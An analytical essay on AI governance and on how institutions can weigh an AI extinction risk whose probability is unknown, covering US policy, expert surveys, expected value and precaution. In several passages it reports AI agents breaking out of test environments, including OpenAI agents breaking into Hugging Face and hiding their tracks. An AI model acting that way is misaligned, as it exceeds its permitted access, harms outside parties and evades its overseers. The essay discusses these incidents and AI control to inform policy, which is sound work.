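People who want faster development usually begin with what would be lost by delay. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary at the US State Department, said in June 2026 that governments should approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" and not mainly through restriction. Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports his alternative, "innovation sovereignty". Free-market countries would work together, and a country's independence would depend on what it can contribute to future breakthroughs, not on building every part of the technology itself. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, appealed to freedom, saying that government control of innovation gives some people "the power to limit what everyone else can create". Trump appealed to growth and promised not to stifle something that would be "bigger than the industrial revolution".

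There is a good argument against early regulation. Many people can die when a new drug arrives two years late, and those deaths are much more certain than an extinction. Regulators can also be wrong, and a rule made too early may protect established companies from better competitors. An admirer of the American position would add that some country will lead in AI and that it should be a democracy. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* praised Kratsios in 2025 for telling the UN that it would not dictate American policy.

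The figures for poor countries support wider access more than speed. The World Bank has said that AI could let developing countries achieve a century of development in a decade if they close gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills. The International Monetary Fund estimates a much smaller gain for sub-Saharan Africa, about 4% over ten years. A clinic without reliable electricity cannot make much use of today's models, so delaying the next frontier model by a year would probably do it little harm. The argument for speed is more convincing where scientists already use the best models and could do more with better ones.

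### Why the White House accepted auditors

On 14 September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. On 29 September he and the leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). That deadline is a month before minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due, on 31 January 2027.

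This is less of a reversal than it looks. At the UN, Trump had said that "we have to be careful" with AI and had rejected control by an international body, which the accord does not create. The advantage of the aviation comparison is that a company can hire an auditor to check for weak security without anyone conceding that AI might kill people. The companies also had little reason to resist, since Amodei had asked for outside evaluators two weeks earlier.

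Politics may also have mattered. The midterm elections were five weeks away, most Americans thought AI was moving too fast, and a voluntary accord let the president show that he was acting without supporting a new law. Nothing published so far shows which of these reasons mattered most. The January standards will be better evidence of how seriously the government takes loss of control, especially if they cover models still in internal testing. It will also matter whether auditors can publish their findings and whether companies face consequences for missing deadlines, because a voluntary accord has no obvious penalty.

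Someone trying to persuade a sceptical government would do better to ask for a safeguard before asking for global governance. The United States refused global governance two years in a row but accepted auditors within a week of the second refusal.

### One name for two things

In September 2025 Britain's deputy prime minister, David Lammy, used the word "superintelligence" as researchers do when he told the UN Security Council that it "is on the horizon" (*We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security*). A year later Trump announced that the US government would call all AI "super intelligence". An executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to use the term but left the legal definition of AI unchanged, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026).

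The change makes some important sentences ambiguous. Anadolu Agency's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti* reports Kratsios telling the Council that the United States rejects any globalist system for controlling super intelligence. He could have been refusing international rules for AI in general, which is the new sense of the word, or for machines that researchers fear nobody will be able to control, which is the old one. The ambiguity also causes trouble for campaigners, because a voter who has picked up the new usage may think that a ban on superintelligence would take away her chatbot. Pollsters who ask about such a ban will now have to define the word in the question.

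There is no sign that Trump meant to confuse anyone. He complained that "artificial" makes AI sound fake, and days before the speech he asked his followers to choose between "superior", "extreme" and "supreme" intelligence. The new name may help his critics a little, since it is awkward to call a technology super intelligent and also say that fears about its power are absurd.

### Has the warning become partisan?

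AP-NORC's September poll showed that the speed of AI development has become a partisan question in the United States, but control of AI mostly has not. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, are behind the federal testing bill. Evangelical leaders close to Trump asked him not to build machines that nobody can control, and his former aide Steve Bannon signed the call to prohibit superintelligence.

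Politicians elsewhere do not divide neatly into left and right on AI either. In Britain, Labour and Conservative MPs sponsored the same shutdown clause. At the UN, Milei opposed regulating AI in advance, but Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, also a conservative, called for an international convention on AI. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, found that even China's leader took a different position from Trump, who wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is".

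This could change quickly. In the late 1990s about half of Republicans and half of Democrats told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 the parties were more than 30 points apart, because party leaders had taken sides and many voters followed them. Trump has taken a side on AI and told his supporters that the argument over it is the climate argument again. If Republicans come to believe him, a partisan gap should appear first in answers about human control, where pollsters have so far found almost none.

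## How should an institution weigh a threat whose probability nobody knows?

A legislature deciding whether to fund inspections or halt a technology wants to know how likely the disaster is. It will hear conflicting answers about AI. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, while the UN's scientific panel found no reliable estimate. Some critics think governments should disregard all such figures.

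### The case against the numbers

Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, make the fullest version of that argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They ask how a forecaster could justify a probability to someone who doubts it. One way is to count past cases, as an insurer does when it sets prices by how often drivers of a certain age crash. There are no past extinctions caused by AI to count, and Narayanan and Kapoor find the usual substitutes, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, too different to help.

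A forecaster can also calculate from a theory, as scientists do with asteroids. They extrapolate from thousands of observed small impacts to estimate how often large ones happen. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact it would take to darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. No comparable theory links the training of an AI model to the end of humanity. A forecaster with neither a count nor a theory is guessing, and Narayanan and Kapoor call such probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers".

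A forecaster might ask people to trust her because of her record, but a good record reveals little about how well someone judges rare events. Suppose one forecaster always knows the true probability, and a second gives the same figures except that he never goes below 1%. Their answers differ only for events with a true chance under 1%, and even then their scores barely differ. The second forecaster could exaggerate the chance of every remote disaster a thousandfold and still have an excellent record. If the lowest figure he will give is ε, the number of forecasts needed to tell the two apart grows roughly as 1/ε⁴ under one common scoring rule and 1/ε⁶ under another. For a minimum of 1%, that means about a hundred million forecasts under the first rule and a trillion under the second.

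Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too high, because people who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers and then work among others who believe it too. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a democratic government should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A guess about extinction would therefore be a poor reason to stop a company from releasing an open model.

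The lack of a count or theory behind the 10% figure is a good reason not to treat it as a measurement, but a weaker reason to reject restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor also write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but they have no count or theory to support that comparison of risks either. They place the burden of proof on people who want to limit freedom, and for that reason leave aside ways forecasters might guess too low. Someone who thinks a company should need permission before exposing others to danger would place the burden on the company. This disagreement is about what people owe one another, so better forecasting could not settle it.

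### Doubts about superintelligence

Other sceptics doubt that anyone is close to building superintelligence. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, replied to the September warnings from Anthropic's employees that nobody knows how to create superintelligence or whether it is possible. He regards the hope that models will design better versions of themselves as an idea futurists have repeated since the 1960s.

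David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, has examined that hope in more detail. He was the guest on Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, recorded in October 2025. In his published work, he argues that ideas get harder to find as a field matures, so researchers must work harder to keep progress steady. He also argues that a single slow step, such as running experiments, can hold back everything that depends on it. He concludes that a claim as extraordinary as runaway self-improvement needs far better evidence than its supporters have given.

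Newport is right that no recipe exists, but its absence is weak evidence about how long it will take to find one. Kestin and Soares point out that AI became good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade before forecasters had predicted. Thorstad's objection can also be answered, because progress could still speed up if problems became twice as hard while a company could put four times as many AI researchers to work on them. Finding out whether it does requires measurements of AI research, which a philosophical argument cannot supply.

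### What the sceptics changed their minds about

Kapoor and Narayanan set out their wider view in April 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They don't mean that AI is unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too.

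The talk *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) was published on 13 July 2026, just before Hugging Face announced the break-in. In it, Narayanan maintained that this view is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through AI that improves itself. That exception covers much of what people who fear extinction worry about.

By September, Kapoor and Narayanan had changed their minds on several points. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity. They now see an urgent need for technical and policy measures, and want companies to be liable for what their agents do. These concessions are substantial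 because people can keep a tool under control only if its makers use the controls.

They have not given up the main idea. They think the incidents support what they call the continuity hypothesis, because the public learned about rogue agents while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their tracks. The changes they list do not include a new opinion on whether anyone can estimate the chance of extinction. The break-in at Hugging Face did not require one, because it killed nobody and provided neither a count of extinctions nor a theory of how they happen.

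Kapoor and Narayanan would spend additional money on control before alignment. Control methods contain an agent whatever its goals, while alignment tries to give it the right goals. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that control alone can be enough. Who is right depends largely on whether agents will keep failing in small, visible ways before they can fail catastrophically. If they do, institutions can wait for evidence and then respond. The clumsy agents of 2026 are good evidence that this generation of models fails visibly, but a later generation could be better at hiding its failures.

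### What experts answer when someone asks

Surveys show what well-informed people believe, though they cannot make up for the lack of a count or a theory. In late 2022, AI experts and people with outstanding forecasting records spent months in a tournament trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median forecaster put it at 0.38%. The middle half of the AI experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Narayanan and Kapoor note that few people changed their minds. The organisers tried again with 22 people who disagreed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that much of the disagreement came from differences in worldview that went beyond AI.

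The best-known survey of AI researchers dates from October 2023, almost three years before the Hugging Face incident. Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts wrote to everyone they could reach who had recently published in six leading conferences and journals, and 2,778 people replied. Each person got one of three versions of a question about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5% when the question asked about "future AI advances" and 10% when it asked only about people's inability to control AI. But losing control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways together. The second median was probably higher because naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine.

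The choice of average changes the figure even more than the wording does. The mean answer to the first version was 16.2%, more than three times the median, because a minority gave very high figures. A campaigner who quotes the mean and a company that quotes the median can both cite the survey accurately.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the survey and its ties to effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the invitation did not mention risk and that about 95% of people who started the survey finished it. The median was also 5% among researchers who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, which makes it unlikely that activists produced the result. But only 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and those who did not may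 think differently even from the participants who had thought little about the subject.

Another reason for caution is that researchers' median estimates of extinction risk did not change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, even though they brought forward their expected date for human-level AI by 13 to 48 years, depending on the question's wording. If they had based their risk estimates on a forecast of how AI would develop, so large a change in the forecast should probably have changed the estimates. The 5% may express a general unease that people naturally write as a small round number. Members of the public are far more easily swayed. In one study, college graduates' median estimate fell from 5% to about 1 in 15 million after they saw the odds of other unlikely events.

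The newest large survey of experts, the ninth round of a regular panel, ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, it asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of the world's people within five years. That would be over 800 million deaths, but not extinction. The panel answered for two scenarios, one of slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and one of rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work.

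| When, and who answered | Question | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2022, AI experts | extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Late 2022, forecasting specialists | the same | 0.38% |
| October 2023, AI researchers | extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI advances | 5% |
| October 2023, AI researchers | the same, from inability to control AI | 10% |
| May–June 2026, AI experts | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100, slow progress | 2% |
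| May–June 2026, AI experts | the same, rapid progress | 10% |

The latest figures show that experts think the danger depends heavily on speed. The question is new, so the figures cannot be used to tell whether experts have become more worried. The panel finished before the Hugging Face break-in, so nobody yet knows how that changed expert opinion.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report more alarming figures in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In late 2025 they questioned 272 experts, who gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody took new precautions. But they defined a catastrophe as either more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion. American policy commonly values a life on the order of $10 million, which would make a million deaths equivalent to a loss of about $10 trillion,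 a hundred times the financial threshold. An expert who expected one very expensive cyberattack could therefore give the same answer as one who expected mass death. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as a summary of beliefs, not as real-world frequencies.

Experts who disagree about the risk of extinction agree much more closely about smaller disasters. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to cause an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or costs $100 billion, the median estimate was 62% among AI experts and 70% among forecasting specialists.

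### A missing estimate is not a low one

Without a reliable estimate of the chance of extinction, nobody can say that it is small. A legislator who hears that no such estimate exists and concludes that she can ignore the danger has made an estimate of her own. AI Impacts similarly argues that any decision to rush or regulate a technology relies on a guess about its harms and benefits.

The surveys give some support to this reply. In 2023, more than half of the researchers gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. But about a quarter of the forecasting specialists in the 2022 tournament gave a figure near zero.

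Governments also act on dangers that have never happened. When the first astronauts came back from the Moon in 1969, NASA quarantined them for about three weeks in case they had brought back a dangerous microbe. It had no past cases to count, and most scientists thought lunar life very unlikely. NASA ended the practice after three landings with no sign of life. The quarantine was easy to accept because it was cheap, it affected few people, and NASA could find out whether it was necessary. A worldwide halt to advanced AI would be expensive and affect nearly everyone, and scientists have not agreed on a test for when it could end. So the example supports acting without a known probability, but mainly when the action costs little.

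### Expected value and Pascal's mugging

The standard way to weigh an uncertain loss is to multiply its size by its probability. A one-in-a-hundred chance of losing £10,000 has an expected cost of £100, so a precaution that removes it is worth buying for £60. This rule makes people state their assumptions, but it gives strange results when the loss is enormous and the chance is tiny.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called the problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks you for five pounds and threatens to use magic powers to kill a thousand trillion people if you refuse. If you think there is one chance in a trillion that he is telling the truth, the expected loss is a thousand lives, which is surely worth five pounds to prevent. If you still refuse, he only has to name a larger number. Narayanan and Kapoor see a similar danger in the argument that extinction would prevent the existence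 of all future people. If that loss is almost unlimited, even a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else a government does.

An institution could ignore very small chances, but any cut-off can be abused. If a government ignored risks below one in a million, ten thousand laboratories could each run a risk just under the limit and together create an almost 1% chance of disaster. An institution could also become more sceptical as the claimed stakes grow, but nobody has agreed how much more. Tiny chances also make it hard to tell whether a measure helps. A pause in AI development that removes a one-in-a-million chance of disaster may add a two-in-a-million chance by letting a more reckless country take the lead.

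Thorstad disputes the size of the stakes instead. Suppose each century that humanity survives is worth v, and the chance of extinction in every century is r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. If a measure cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, to (1 − f)r, the gain is exactly fv, whatever r is. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is therefore worth a tenth of one century. A higher risk means there is more danger to remove now but lowers the expected value of the future, and the two effects cancel out. The stakes are astronomical only if the risk later falls sharply and stays low. Some people who fear superintelligence expect this because they think humanity has to solve the problem only once, but they need to defend that forecast too.

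The comparison with a mugging works only if the chance is tiny. A 2% risk is not tiny, and people insure their houses against fires that are much less likely. A critic who argues that nobody knows the probability cannot consistently dismiss the warning by saying the probability is tiny.

### Precautions carry risks too

The precautionary principle is meant for cases where probabilities are unknown. In its mild form, which governments adopted for the environment at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Few people object to that, but it doesn't settle which measures are cost-effective. In its strong form, nobody may go ahead with a potentially dangerous activity until they have shown that it is safe. Campaigners who want to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is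 safe are applying the strong form.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects to the strong form of the precautionary principle because precautions can be dangerous too. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany closed nuclear power stations that might have had an accident and partly replaced them with coal, whose pollution kills people every year. A halt to AI could delay medical research or leave defenders with weaker tools than attackers. If every option carries some chance of serious harm, a rule against taking such chances forbids all of them, including doing nothing.

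In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan suggested a more workable test in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. They accept that precaution is sometimes justified, but they want stronger reasons for it when a measure responds to harm that nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They add that restrictions on dangerous AI will be hard to enforce, because rivals can match the best models within months. They would rather make society more resilient, so that an attack does less damage.

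They wrote this mainly about misuse, where a company sells a tool and a criminal does the harm. It applies less well to loss of control. OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, so a rule on how OpenAI tests its agents restricts the company responsible for harm that has already happened. By their standard, such a rule needs much less justification than a ban on open models.

### A worked decision

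In an invented example, a safety measure costs 500 units and cuts the chance of a 1,000,000-unit loss by a tenth, from p to 0.9p. The measure is worth 0.1 × p × 1,000,000, or 100,000p, which is more than its cost when p is above 0.5%.

Someone who puts the chance at 0.1% expects a benefit of 100 units and votes against. Her colleague puts it at 5%, expects 5,000 units and votes in favour. Both probabilities lie within the range that experts gave in the 2022 tournament, and neither person has miscalculated or been dishonest. They could argue at length without finding a fact that would settle their disagreement.

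Now suppose the measure also prevents ordinary harm. Live monitoring, for example, might catch AI agents when they leave their test environment, including the many cases that lead to nothing worse than stolen data. If such break-ins would otherwise cost 3,000 units and the monitoring prevents a fifth of them, it saves 600 units, which covers its cost before any reduction in extinction risk is counted. Both colleagues can vote for it, and so can a third who considers extinction impossible. The last column of the table shows a halt to development that costs 20,000 units and halves the risk.

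| Chance of the catastrophe | Measure alone | Measure that also prevents ordinary harm | Halt to development |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −500 | +100 | −20,000 |
| 0.1% | −400 | +200 | −19,500 |
| 5% | +4,500 | +5,100 | +5,000 |

The assumption that monitoring cuts the risk of extinction by a tenth is as doubtful as the probability itself, because nobody has measured this effect. If monitoring cuts the risk by only a hundredth, a measure that does nothing else is worthwhile only when the chance of extinction is above 5%, and even the worried colleague has no reason to vote for it. A measure that also prevents ordinary harm can still be justified, since investigators can count the break-ins it stops.

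The company that runs the agents would calculate differently. Suppose it is worth 50,000 units and can lose no more than that. To the company, the measure alone is worth only 5,000p, so it pays only if p is above 10%. A chief executive who put the risk at 5% would expect the company to lose money by adopting it. Saeri and colleagues found this mismatch in their experts' answers, which identified users and the public as most exposed to AI's risks, but developers and governments as mainly responsible for reducing them. There may therefore be a case for a legal duty even where everybody agrees on the probability.

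Narayanan and Kapoor recommend choosing policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. In September, they named several candidates, including research into controlling agents, turning known methods into tools companies can use, and standards for how companies organise their safety work. People who fear extinction can also support all of these.

The usual objection is that such measures may be too weak. Live monitoring would not satisfy someone who puts the risk at 5%, because most of that risk would remain. A legislature may also be tempted to choose whatever is easy, but if it adopts only what nobody opposes, it in effect sides with the colleague who puts the risk at 0.1%. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026), Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar asked 24 American experts in early 2025 to judge 11 kinds of measure. The experts thought the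 most promising were voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks, and they put compulsory audits and standards among the least promising. But they were judging partly on feasibility, more than a year before the break-in, and had little enthusiasm for most of the options.

A committee that trusts both colleagues equally can still work out how much better evidence would be worth. On average it expects the halt to bring 12,750 units of benefit at a cost of 20,000, so it votes against it. If it could first learn which colleague was right, it would order the halt half the time and gain 5,000 units when it did. That is an average gain of 2,500 units, which is the most it should spend on finding out. For the measure that costs 500, the same calculation gives only 200 units, because the committee would have adopted that measure anyway. Research into the risk is therefore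 worth most to people considering the most drastic measures, provided the answer arrives before the catastrophe would.
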